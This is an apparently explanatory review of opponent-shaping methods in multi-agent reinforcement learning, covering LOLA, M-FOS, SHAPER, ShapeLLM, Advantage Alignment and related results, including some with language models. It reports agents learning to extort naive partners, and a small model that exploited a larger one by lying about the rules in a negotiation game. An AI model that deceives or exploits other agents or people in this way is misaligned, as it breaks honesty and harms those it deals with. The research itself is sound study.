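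A could also earn more by assuming that B learns faster than it does. *COLA* (2022) points out that the learning rate LOLA assumes for its partner may differ from the partner's real rate. In this game, A would earn the full 0.5 if it assumed a rate of 1, whatever B's real rate was. But if it assumed a rate of 2, it would settle at x = 2 and earn nothing, and at any higher assumed rate it would do worse than a naive learner.

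### What LOLA has to know about the partner

To compute its update, a LOLA agent needs the partner's parameters, reward function and learning rule. It also needs second derivatives across both agents' parameters, which it can calculate exactly only in very simple games. In larger games, it has to estimate them from play by combining the partner's reward at each moment with the gradients of both agents' action probabilities up to then. These estimates are noisy, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games to make them.

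When the partner's parameters are hidden, a LOLA agent can watch the partner play, fit a model to its actions and use the model's parameters instead. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With fitted models the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour. This is partly because different sets of parameters can produce identical behaviour, so watching a network play can never recover its exact parameters.

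*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to shape the partner's beliefs about the other players rather than its parameters. The method improved behaviour in controlled games with mixed motives. In richer games with hidden roles, its results depended heavily on the scale of the gradients and the quality of the critic, the network that estimates how much reward to expect.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle for language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) say that LOLA's computational complexity is quadratic in the number of parameters and call it impractical at that scale. For two models with two billion parameters each, the cross-derivative would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. This figure slightly overstates the difficulty, since software can compute the product LOLA needs without writing out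 the whole matrix, but doing so doesn't reduce the noise.

### When both agents try to shape

A LOLA agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false if the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* describes two such agents as "arrogant" because each expects the other to adapt but doesn't account for being shaped itself.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a small game to show the damage. Two people sit on a tandem bicycle facing in opposite directions, and choose how hard to pedal forwards, x and y. Each wants to make its own loss as small as possible:

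$$L^1 = (x + y)^2 - 2x \qquad\qquad L^2 = (x + y)^2 - 2y$$

Both agents find it easier to pedal forwards, but if both do so, they push against each other. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their losses then average zero. Neither can gain by changing only its own effort, so naive learners that reach this fixed point stay there.

LOLA agents move away from this game's fixed points. Each predicts that the other will ease off if it pedals harder, so both pedal harder and neither eases off. With a learning rate of 0.1, they end up where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues proved that wherever LOLA agents settle in this game, their combined loss is higher than at the fixed points. A smaller learning rate reduces this extra loss but slows learning.

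In the worked example, A also gained by leaving the naive learners' fixed point, x = y = 0. This worked because B responded as a naive learner, as A had predicted. The same update helps or hurts depending on whether the prediction about the partner is true. A wrong prediction leads to large losses in Chicken, where two players who both refuse to swerve lose 100 points each. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in that game.

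A LOLA agent could instead assume that its partner also uses LOLA. But this requires third derivatives, and modeling a partner that makes the same assumption would require fourth derivatives, and so on.

Letcher and colleagues looked for a compromise between shaping and stability. If an agent keeps LOLA's anticipation term and drops the shaping term, the result is a method called LookAhead. They proved that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points when it starts close enough to them and its learning rate is small enough. However, LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because they have given up influencing each other. Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, adds back a fraction p of the shaping term:

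*SOS update = LookAhead update + p × shaping term*

At every step the algorithm chooses p between 0 and 1. If the full shaping term would push the update against LookAhead's direction, the algorithm shrinks p until the scaled term no longer does. It also shrinks p towards zero when the naive gradients become small, as they do near a fixed point. SOS agents can therefore shape strongly early in training but settle only at fixed points of the original game. In the tandem game their losses averaged zero. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma they learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, about as reliably as LOLA agents did.

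Because of this stability, SOS can't keep agents at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, though it can help them reach a better equilibrium. The worked example has only one fixed point, x = y = 0, so if both agents used SOS and converged, A would end up with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because mutual tit-for-tat is itself a fixed point and SOS only has to guide the agents there rather than to mutual defection.

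### Learning to shape from many updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, dropped the prediction of the partner's step. Their method, M-FOS, treats shaping as a game of its own, which they call the meta-game. One move in the meta-game is a whole episode of the ordinary game:

1. The shaper chooses the policy it will use in the next episode.
2. The two agents play the episode, and the shaper's reward in the meta-game is its return from it.
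3. The partner updates its parameters by whatever learning rule it has.
4. The shaper observes the result and chooses its next policy.

After many such moves, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the shaper to raise its total reward:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} V^A(\phi^A_t, \phi^B_t), \qquad \phi^B_{t+1} = f(\phi^A_t, \phi^B_t)$$

Here φ stands for the agents' policies in episode t, and f is the partner's learning rule. The shaper can learn by trying different behaviors and seeing how the partner changes, so it doesn't need to know f or differentiate it.

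The worked example shows what such a shaper could learn. Suppose the meta-game lasts five episodes, B starts at y = 0, and B updates at a rate of 0.5 after each episode. The best plan for A is to set x to 0.94, 0.88, 0.75, 0.5 and finally 0. A gives up the most at the start, when it has the most episodes left to benefit. It gives up nothing in the last episode, because B's next update comes too late to benefit it. This plan brings A 1.23 points in total, compared with 0.91 for holding x at LOLA's value of 0.5 throughout. Holding x at 1 would bring only 0.56, so full commitment is a poor plan when A has little time to benefit.

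Training M-FOS takes a great deal of experience. In the simple matrix games, each run of the meta-game covered 100 partner updates, and Lu and colleagues ran 4,096 copies in parallel, for a total of about 410,000 partner updates per batch. This was feasible because each policy consisted of only five probabilities and the researchers could calculate returns exactly. In the Coin Game, where the partner was a neural network, they reduced each run to 16 partner updates and the batch to 512 parallel copies.

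The information M-FOS needed about its partner also varied. In the matrix games, the shaper could read the partner's full policy after every update, which gave it as much access to parameters as LOLA has. In the Coin Game, it saw only the record of past play. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) treats both as versions of the same method and notes that the record can stand in for the policies when past play represents them well enough.

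Two M-FOS agents can train against each other without computing an endless chain of derivatives, but the outcome is unstable and depends heavily on their starting policies. Lu and colleagues addressed this by pairing each M-FOS agent with naive learners at first, then gradually replacing the naive learners with other M-FOS agents.

### Giving the shaper a memory

A shaper that updates only after many partner updates has fixed parameters between its own updates, so it can respond to changes in its partner only if it remembers what has happened. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. If the shaper has no memory, its partner learns the best reply to its fixed policy, and the only safe policy is to choose all three moves equally often. A shaper with memory can notice what its partner has just learned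 and switch to a move that beats it.

Khan and colleagues distinguish history, the memory of the current episode, from context, the memory of earlier episodes. An agent needs history to reward or punish its partner's last move, while context shows how the partner is learning. M-FOS stores the two in separate networks, one that plays the game and another that adjusts the first one's behavior between episodes.

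SHAPER uses a single recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next as a running memory. Most agents clear this state when an episode ends, but SHAPER keeps it for the whole trial, the sequence of episodes over which the partner learns. It clears the state only when a new trial begins with a new partner. Training updates the shaper's parameters only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over all the episodes.

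Shaping is more complicated when a partner plays many games in parallel and learns from all of them at once. Each copy of the shaper observes only its own game, which isn't enough to explain why the partner changed. Khan and colleagues let the copies share information by mixing each copy's hidden state with the average across the batch. This helped M-FOS in some environments, but SHAPER usually did well without it.

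In the longer and more complex games tested, only evolutionary training produced agents that could effectively shape their partners' learning. Evolutionary training tries out slightly altered copies of a policy and moves towards the ones with the highest total reward, without estimating which actions produced that reward. Policy gradients, which rely on such estimates, work poorly when a useful action increases reward only after several partner updates and thousands of other actions.

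Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't carry a hidden state from one episode to the next, so ShapeLLM, a method by Garcia Segura and colleagues, writes the memory into the prompt. The shaper reads the last pair of moves and a running count of every outcome in the trial so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, the count might show that both agents have cooperated once and both have defected three times. The counts keep the prompt short but lose the order of events. The shaper can also use their total to estimate roughly how far the trial has run, which it would need to know to stop investing in shaping the other agent near the end.

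Each trial contained five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The partner, a naive learner, updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the fifth, to raise its reward over the whole trial. Both agents used PPO, so the shaper's only advantages were the longer return and the running count.

All the training ran on a single graphics processor and changed only a small set of added parameters. The tasks were also small. Each game offered two actions, and every move was a single token. Garcia Segura and colleagues name as limitations that they used one small model and that the agents did not talk to each other.

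ShapeLLM also seems to differ from M-FOS and SHAPER in keeping the same partner across trials. M-FOS and SHAPER start each trial with a fresh partner, so the shaper learns a general method of steering that kind of learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe starting both agents once, at the beginning of training, and testing that same pair, so their shaper may have learned to steer one particular partner as it developed. They repeated the experiment with partners that began more or less inclined to cooperate, and shaping succeeded against all of them, but they trained a new shaper for each.

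### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, went back to changing the update rule, but removed the second derivatives and the simulated partner update. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more valuable that action is to it. Under these assumptions, agent 1 can steer its partner by changing how much the partner's actions are worth.

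When the partner does something that turns out well for agent 1, agent 1 should be generous afterwards. This makes the action more rewarding for the partner, so the partner does it more often. If the action turns out badly for agent 1, agent 1 should be ungenerous afterwards to make the action less rewarding.

The method expresses this through advantages. An agent's advantage at time t, written $A_t$, is the amount by which its return exceeds what it would normally expect. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage in the policy gradient with:

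$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k \right) A^2_t$$

The bracket adds up agent 1's past advantages, giving more weight to recent ones, so it measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage now. The number β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount rate. The effect of the added term depends on the signs of its two factors:

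| | Action is good for the partner | Action is bad for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Past has gone well for agent 1** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Past has gone badly for agent 1** | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose β and γ are both 1, and cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1.5 for its partner. If agent 1's past advantages add up to 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.5, so training reinforces cooperation even though it immediately disadvantages agent 1. If they add up to −2, the modified advantage is −3.5, so training discourages cooperation. Agents trained this way learn to reciprocate, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma they learned something close to tit-for-tat.

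The method doesn't use the partner's parameters, but it needs the partner's rewards to train a second critic that estimates the partner's advantages. Because of this, Duque and colleagues made the agents' valuations public in a negotiation game where they are normally private. Otherwise, their method would have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

The extra computation is small enough for the method to be practical with language models. Piche and colleagues even trained them without critics. They ran several games from the same random starting conditions and measured each agent's advantage by comparing its return in one game with its average return in the others. The agents needed one another's advantages only during training. After training, each is an ordinary language model that sees only its own side of the game.

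Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under restrictive assumptions about the policy's gradients. They also proved that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The added term is zero there, so the method avoids LOLA's problem in the tandem game. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method preserves bad outcomes as well as good ones. Because it preserves equilibria, it would also leave A at x = 0 in the worked example, without the gain from commitment. The method depends on agents still exploring when their interaction begins to go well.

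*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies a version for more than two agents, which adds one such term for each partner. Every term contains the same bracketed quantity, which measures how well the agent itself has done in the past. An agent that has done badly because of one partner therefore becomes less generous to all its partners, including those that treated it well.

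### Which assumptions a real training run would meet

A developer who trains two models in one process has the parameters, reward function and learning rate of each, so the information LOLA requires would be easier to get than if rival companies trained the models. But an ordinary policy gradient includes neither the cross-derivative used in LOLA nor the partner's advantage used in Advantage Alignment, so a training run would use either method only if someone added it.

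M-FOS-style shaping could arise by accident, because it needs only ordinary reinforcement learning and a return that spans several of the partner's updates. Co-training often updates both agents after the same batch of play, so neither agent's return spans an update to the other. But a developer could create these conditions unintentionally, for example by updating a small model after every task and a large one only after a long series of tasks, with the large model's reward summed over the series.

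The repetition in M-FOS and SHAPER is much less realistic, because their shapers practised on a succession of new partners, whereas a developer trains a large model once or a few times. ShapeLLM is closer to a real training run if its shaper did learn alongside a single partner, but it has been shown only in games with two actions.

The partners in these experiments also learned only from playing the shaper. A real model usually learns from many other tasks at the same time, and developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the worked example, if only a tenth of B's training came from playing A and the rest had no effect on y, B's effective learning rate would be 0.05. A one-step shaper would then settle at x = 0.05 and gain almost nothing. A shaper with a long enough horizon could still gain nearly as much as before, because B would still eventually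 reach y = x. If B's other training pulled y back towards zero, even a long-horizon shaper would gain less.

Real training runs easily meet the assumption that the partner is a naive learner. Piche and colleagues observe that developers train today's agents as naive learners, and every method described here can exploit or guide such a partner.

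## What happens when such agents meet other learners

When Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a ShapeLLM shaper with a naive learner, the shaper earned almost all the points. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained pairs from five random seeds, then had each pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, whereas two naive learners averaged 1.00 each.

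They made the same comparison in three other games. In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. In Chicken, both players get 2 points if both swerve and lose 5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 3. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 points if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 points if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

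| Average points per round | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, every pair of naive learners ended with one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving, so its partner learned to swerve because going straight would have lost it 5 points. The matching pennies result is stranger because the partner could have averaged zero by choosing at random, yet it lost nearly every round. Its moves must have been predictable.

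Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, the safe choice, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The researchers also got cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Its partner, whose rewards stayed the same, then averaged a reward of 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with both players' combined points worked less well, because the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating while its partner defected.

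The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. A naive learner that also saw a running tally of outcomes gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, it outscored its partner 2.60 to 1.38, but trailed 1.00 to 3.00 when the partner started with different tendencies.

How the prompt presented the game affected the results somewhat. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the partner's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the two actions in reverse order, both agents began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and some pairs learned nothing else until the researchers added a reward for exploring.

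### Why the partner kept cooperating

The partner's average of 0.10 points a round is puzzling, because it would have got at least 1 by always defecting. Ordinary extortion leaves the partner with more than 1, so training it to raise its score can keep it cooperating. The two averages imply that this partner cooperated in nearly every round, while the shaper did so in only 3 or 4% of them. If the shaper responds only to the last move, cooperating raises the partner's score only when it makes the shaper at least 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, and this shaper cooperated too rarely for that.

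Slow learning alone can't explain the result either, because the partner had the same training settings as the naive learners that reached mutual defection. The course of training suggests instead that the partner may have almost stopped trying defection by the time it became the better choice. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while and then slowly stopped cooperating. During the steady period, the partner may have learned to cooperate almost every time, which would have left it few examples of defection to learn from. It updated on 100 moves at a time, so if it defected 1% of the time, each update would include about one example. Its training also penalised it for drifting from the original model, which already tended to cooperate.

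This explanation is an inference. The final games measured only how the pair played when training stopped, so the partner might have recovered from 0.10 with more training.

A control experiment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the sequence of events matters. Their method, DUOS, trains a small network to serve as an agent's update rule. After each 20-round match, the network updates the agent's policy based on the agent's own record of play. The researchers tested DUOS in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator brings 5 points instead of 4. Over 50 matches, a naive learner's cooperation rose from about half of rounds to 92.9%, while the DUOS agent's fell to 16.4%. The naive learner averaged 0.90, again less than it could have guaranteed itself by defecting.

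Lee and colleagues then repeated the matches with the DUOS agent fixed at its final policy from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final policy could exploit a cooperative partner but could not make a partner cooperative. In the earlier matches, the partner's cooperation came from the way the DUOS agent changed its policy over time.

Every series of DUOS matches started with a new partner, but the ShapeLLM shaper probably kept the same partner throughout training. It would then have had far longer than the five updates in a single trial to entrench that partner's habits. Shapers earned at least 3.95 whether their partners initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But each shaper had trained with its own partner, so the study doesn't show whether a trained shaper could exploit a partner it hadn't trained with. This matters less for co-training,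 where the same agents usually develop together.

### How two shapers can push each other towards cooperation

So far the shaper's partner has been a naive learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, explains in three steps how agents that extort naive learners can come to cooperate with one another.

A shaper first trains against naive learners. Its return covers many of their updates, so it learns that rewarding some of their cooperation makes them cooperate more. It learns to extort them even if it starts out always defecting.

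Now suppose that two extorters meet, and that each cooperates half the time after the other cooperates and never after it defects. With the payoffs used by Garcia Segura and colleagues, they soon defect in every round and earn 1 point each. But if one player cooperates in a share x of rounds, the other returns half of those moves, and the first player earns:

$$1 + 3(0.5x) - x = 1 + 0.5x$$

Each player can therefore earn more by cooperating more, for example by sometimes cooperating after a defection. In the experiments, agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

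A group needs both shapers and naive learners to reach cooperation. In experiments that Meulemans and colleagues ran with 32 random seeds, groups made up entirely of shapers stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, a shaper never sees another agent learn during the period its return covers, so it gets no evidence that its behaviour can change anyone else's. Naive learners draw each shaper away from defection towards extortion, and other shapers then draw it towards cooperation. In a mixed group, everyone always defecting is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

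The same account explains why LOLA agents sometimes cooperate. If a LOLA agent imagines its partner taking only a few naive learning steps, the imagined partner still behaves much like the real one, which is also a shaper, so the update contains both pressures. With 20 steps, the imagined partner behaves too differently from the real one, and only the pressure to extort remains. Looking further ahead lets a shaper take more from a naive learner, but pairs of agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned little and did worse than pairs that looked only a few steps ahead. When the researchers trained a new naive learner against one of the 20-step agents, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which confirmed that the agent had learned extortion rather than plain defection.

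These first experiments calculated each agent's gradient exactly. Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a method that estimates the gradient from play and accounts for partners that learn from many games at once. They used it to train recurrent networks that had to work out from past play what kind of partner they faced. In a mixed group, these networks extorted the naive learners and cooperated with one another. Without the naive learners, they failed to cooperate. When the same networks were trained in a mixed group with M-FOS's update, the whole group ended up defecting. The researchers attribute this to M-FOS giving rewards from the current episode too much weight relative to those from later episodes.

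COALA-PG was also tested in a more complex game, where two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other, freezing it for a while. Shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods, so shaping that favours one agent can leave its partner better off too. Shapers trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly between themselves.

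The evidence for extortion is firmer than the evidence for cooperation. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG because no code was available, and reproduced its success against naive learners. Their version did not reproduce cooperation in mixed groups, scoring 0.035 on a test with a pass mark of 0.5. The reconstruction may be at fault, but the cooperative result still has no independent replication.

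### Extortion without a shaping algorithm

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got similar results without a shaping algorithm in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Meulemans is also an author of this study, so it tests the explanation further, but not independently.

The agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. They played half their games with another learning agent and half with fixed strategies chosen at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

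Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy-gradient method. PPI trains a model to predict how games will unfold and favours actions that lead to high rewards in simulated play. Neither method includes a term for the partner's learning or counts rewards beyond the current game. With both, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

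To find out why, the researchers studied each step separately. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, because the agent adapts using its record of the game while its parameters stay the same.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt. It earned about 0.9 points a round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, where mutual cooperation brings 1 and mutual defection 0. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it found a complex adversarial strategy against that particular partner.

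Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Within each game, each agent's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more, and the parameter updates then reinforced that cooperation. This worked with PPI. With A2C, the agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

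Either of two changes to the mixed training made the agents defect. In the first, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that agents met only other learners. With PPI, they also pretrained the model on random moves instead of the original data, so the missing partners weren't the only difference. The second change is easier to interpret, because the researchers kept the same mixture of partners but told each agent whom it was facing. The agents no longer had to work out a partner's strategy from its moves. Without that adaptation, there was little for another agent to extort, so the pressure that had drawn agents away from defection disappeared.

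This is the closest evidence so far that shaping can arise without anyone designing the training to produce it. Nobody gave the agents a longer return or access to their partners' parameters, or assigned an agent in the mixed group to be the shaper. Ordinary training was enough because an in-context learner adapts during the episode, early enough for its partner's return to include the benefit. Training then reinforces the partner's moves that caused the adaptation.

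The experiment still does not show that one agent will steer another's parameter updates. Extortion worked on a partner whose parameters were frozen, so it did not depend on changing them. The networks were also tiny and played only one game. Weis and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to large models because these already learn in context and train on varied data. That is plausible, but the same ability to adapt could make large models exploitable, as the frozen agent was.

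Ordinary training of language models against copies of themselves has so far produced greedy agents instead. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters on three games that reward selfishness in the short term, and the models learned to play greedily every time. Adding earlier versions of an agent as partners did not help unless the researchers also used Advantage Alignment. Without it, agents trained with earlier versions averaged exactly 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection. This fits the finding that agents need varied partners, if an agent's earlier versions are too similar to the current one to provide variety.

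### Equal and unequal partners

The optimistic view is that when all agents can shape each other's learning, they will meet extortion with counter-extortion, which makes cooperation the better option. The pessimistic view is that agents will rarely be equally able to shape each other. One may have a longer memory, update less often or consider rewards further into the future, which leaves the other in the position of a naive learner.

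Lee and colleagues ran tournaments that allow a test of both views. Each pairing played 128 series of 50 matches. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained as shapers against naive learners only. The table gives the first player's average points per round, then the second's:

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88, 1.08 | 3.91, 0.98 | 3.93, 3.94 |
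| SHAPER and naive learner | 3.53, 1.57 | 3.92, 0.98 | 3.82, 3.85 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42, 1.35 | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |
| Payoff if both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The naive learners did badly whenever interests conflicted, as the pessimistic view predicts. But the two shapers did badly together as well. In the prisoner's dilemma they mostly defected, and in Chicken they went straight and crashed. They coordinated well only in the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome. Equal ability was clearly not enough for cooperation. This fits the three-step account, because neither shaper had trained against another shaper before the tournament. (SHAPER narrowly missed the researchers' reproduction standard in the prisoner's dilemma, so its score there may understate the method.)

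DUOS trained against more varied opponents: naive learners, copies of itself, fixed strategies and, later, agents trained to exploit it. When two DUOS agents played the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Agents from separate training runs cooperated at similar rates. But when DUOS trained against its own copies, the researchers gave each copy the average of both payoffs, so some of this cooperation may come from the shared reward rather than mutual shaping.

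Against other shapers, DUOS averaged 1.73 points to M-FOS's 2.00, and 1.93 to SHAPER's 2.13. These scores are higher than M-FOS and SHAPER got against each other, but well below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The same DUOS agents that cooperated with their copies also pushed naive learners below 1 point a round. COALA-PG agents likewise cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners. Both views therefore have some support, but cooperation between shapers does not protect naive learners.

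A shaper can score well without exploiting its partner. A version of LOLA that modelled its partner from observed moves averaged 2.90 against a naive learner, which averaged 2.60, so both came close to full cooperation. DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma tournament even though it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. An agent trained to maximise its own reward has no separate incentive to outscore its partner. The partner suffers when exploitation yields more reward than cooperation, as it often does against a naive learner.

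### Larger models and larger groups

Piche and colleagues tested exploitation in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players exchange messages and divide ten coins. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two players who always ask for all ten coins average 27.5 points each, while two who honestly give every coin to whoever values it more average 50.

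The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they froze and set to a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, partly by lying about the rules. In one kind of exchange, it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock and said it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

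GPT-OSS-120B was frozen, so the smaller model exploited its fixed behaviour rather than its learning. The result still complicates the idea of unequal ability, because the larger model had more general ability but the smaller one had the advantage of training against it. A low reasoning setting may also have made the larger model easier to deceive. In one exchange the researchers examined, it reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner was lying.

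Agents trained with Advantage Alignment were harder to exploit because they reciprocated. They averaged 41.6 points with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, which averaged 30.0. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to cooperate. The Advantage Alignment agents took some advantage of agents trained to maximise both players' total reward, which never retaliated, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1.

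The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original Advantage Alignment result for the prisoner's dilemma in small networks. They had to rebuild the experiment because its code was not available, and none of their six runs succeeded.

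There is much less evidence on groups of more than two agents. Duque and colleagues give a form of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, but Piche and colleagues tested their language models only in pairs. *Leading the Pack* (2023), an earlier study of simpler learners, extended Khan and colleagues' SHAPER method to groups with several shapers and several naive learners. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, the group's total reward was highest when about a third of its members were shapers, and adding more reduced it. In the stag hunt and another game where a majority must cooperate, adding shapers did not increase the total.

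In Snowdrift, by contrast, the group needs only one player to cooperate. More shapers raised the total reward there because they helped settle which naive learner would cooperate while the rest benefited. A developer who looked only at the group's total would see an improvement and miss that one learner bore the burden of cooperating.

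## Which learning rules can be exploited

How much a shaper can gain from a partner depends partly on the partner's learning rule. An experiment measures what one shaper gained from one learner, but a better shaper might have gained more. Game theorists have tried to find the most any shaper could gain. In their usual model, two players repeat the same game for T rounds. The learner chooses its actions by a fixed rule based on past payoffs, while the strategic player can follow any plan.

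The strategic player can profit by leading the learner, which means committing to one way of playing and waiting for the learner to find its best response. It can lead almost any sensible learner this way. It can exploit some learners further by changing its play while they are still responding to what worked earlier.

### Regret and swap regret

Regret is the number of extra points a learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the other player:

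$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_L(a_t, b) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the strategic player's action in round t, $b_t$ is the learner's action and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. It asks what the learner would have gained from the best rule π for replacing its actions, such as "wherever I played Left, play Right instead, and leave the rest alone":

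$$\text{SwapRegret}(T) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_L(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\big]$$

Take the game of the two concerts, with a learner that prefers Bach and so earns 2 points for a shared Bach concert and 1 for a shared Stravinsky concert. Suppose 100 rounds go like this:

| Learner's choice | Rounds | Friend at Bach | Friend at Stravinsky | Learner earned | The other concert would have earned |
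|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Stravinsky | 60 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 50 |

The learner earned 55 points. Always going to Bach would have earned 70 and always going to Stravinsky 65, so its regret is 15. Swapping both choices would have earned 80, so its swap regret is 25. This is the sum of the gains from the two fixed choices, because always going to Bach changes only the rounds spent at Stravinsky (a gain of 15) and always going to Stravinsky changes only the rounds spent at Bach (a gain of 10). A learner with two actions and little regret must therefore also have little swap regret, but this is not true with three or more actions.

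A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. The same is true of swap regret for a no-swap-regret learner.

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a standard no-regret rule. It adds up what each action b would have earned so far, $S_b$, and plays b with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S_b}$, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an action 20 points behind the leading one is about a seventh as likely to be played, and an action 50 points behind is less than a hundredth as likely.

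*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a wider family that includes this rule, the mean-based learners. A mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ if that action's total payoff is more than γT points behind another's, and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. The learner therefore nearly always plays the action with the highest total so far, giving all past payoffs equal weight.

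### Leading a learner to the Stackelberg outcome

The Stackelberg value is the most the strategic player can earn per round by announcing how it will play and letting the learner respond optimally:

$$V = \max_{\alpha} \; \max_{b \,\in\, BR(\alpha)} u_S(\alpha, b)$$

Here α is a mix of the strategic player's actions, BR(α) is the set of the learner's best responses to that mix, and $u_S$ is the strategic player's payoff. For the friend who prefers Stravinsky, the value is 2, because if that friend always goes to Stravinsky, the learner's best response is to go there too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the value is 1, because the other player's best response is always to defect.

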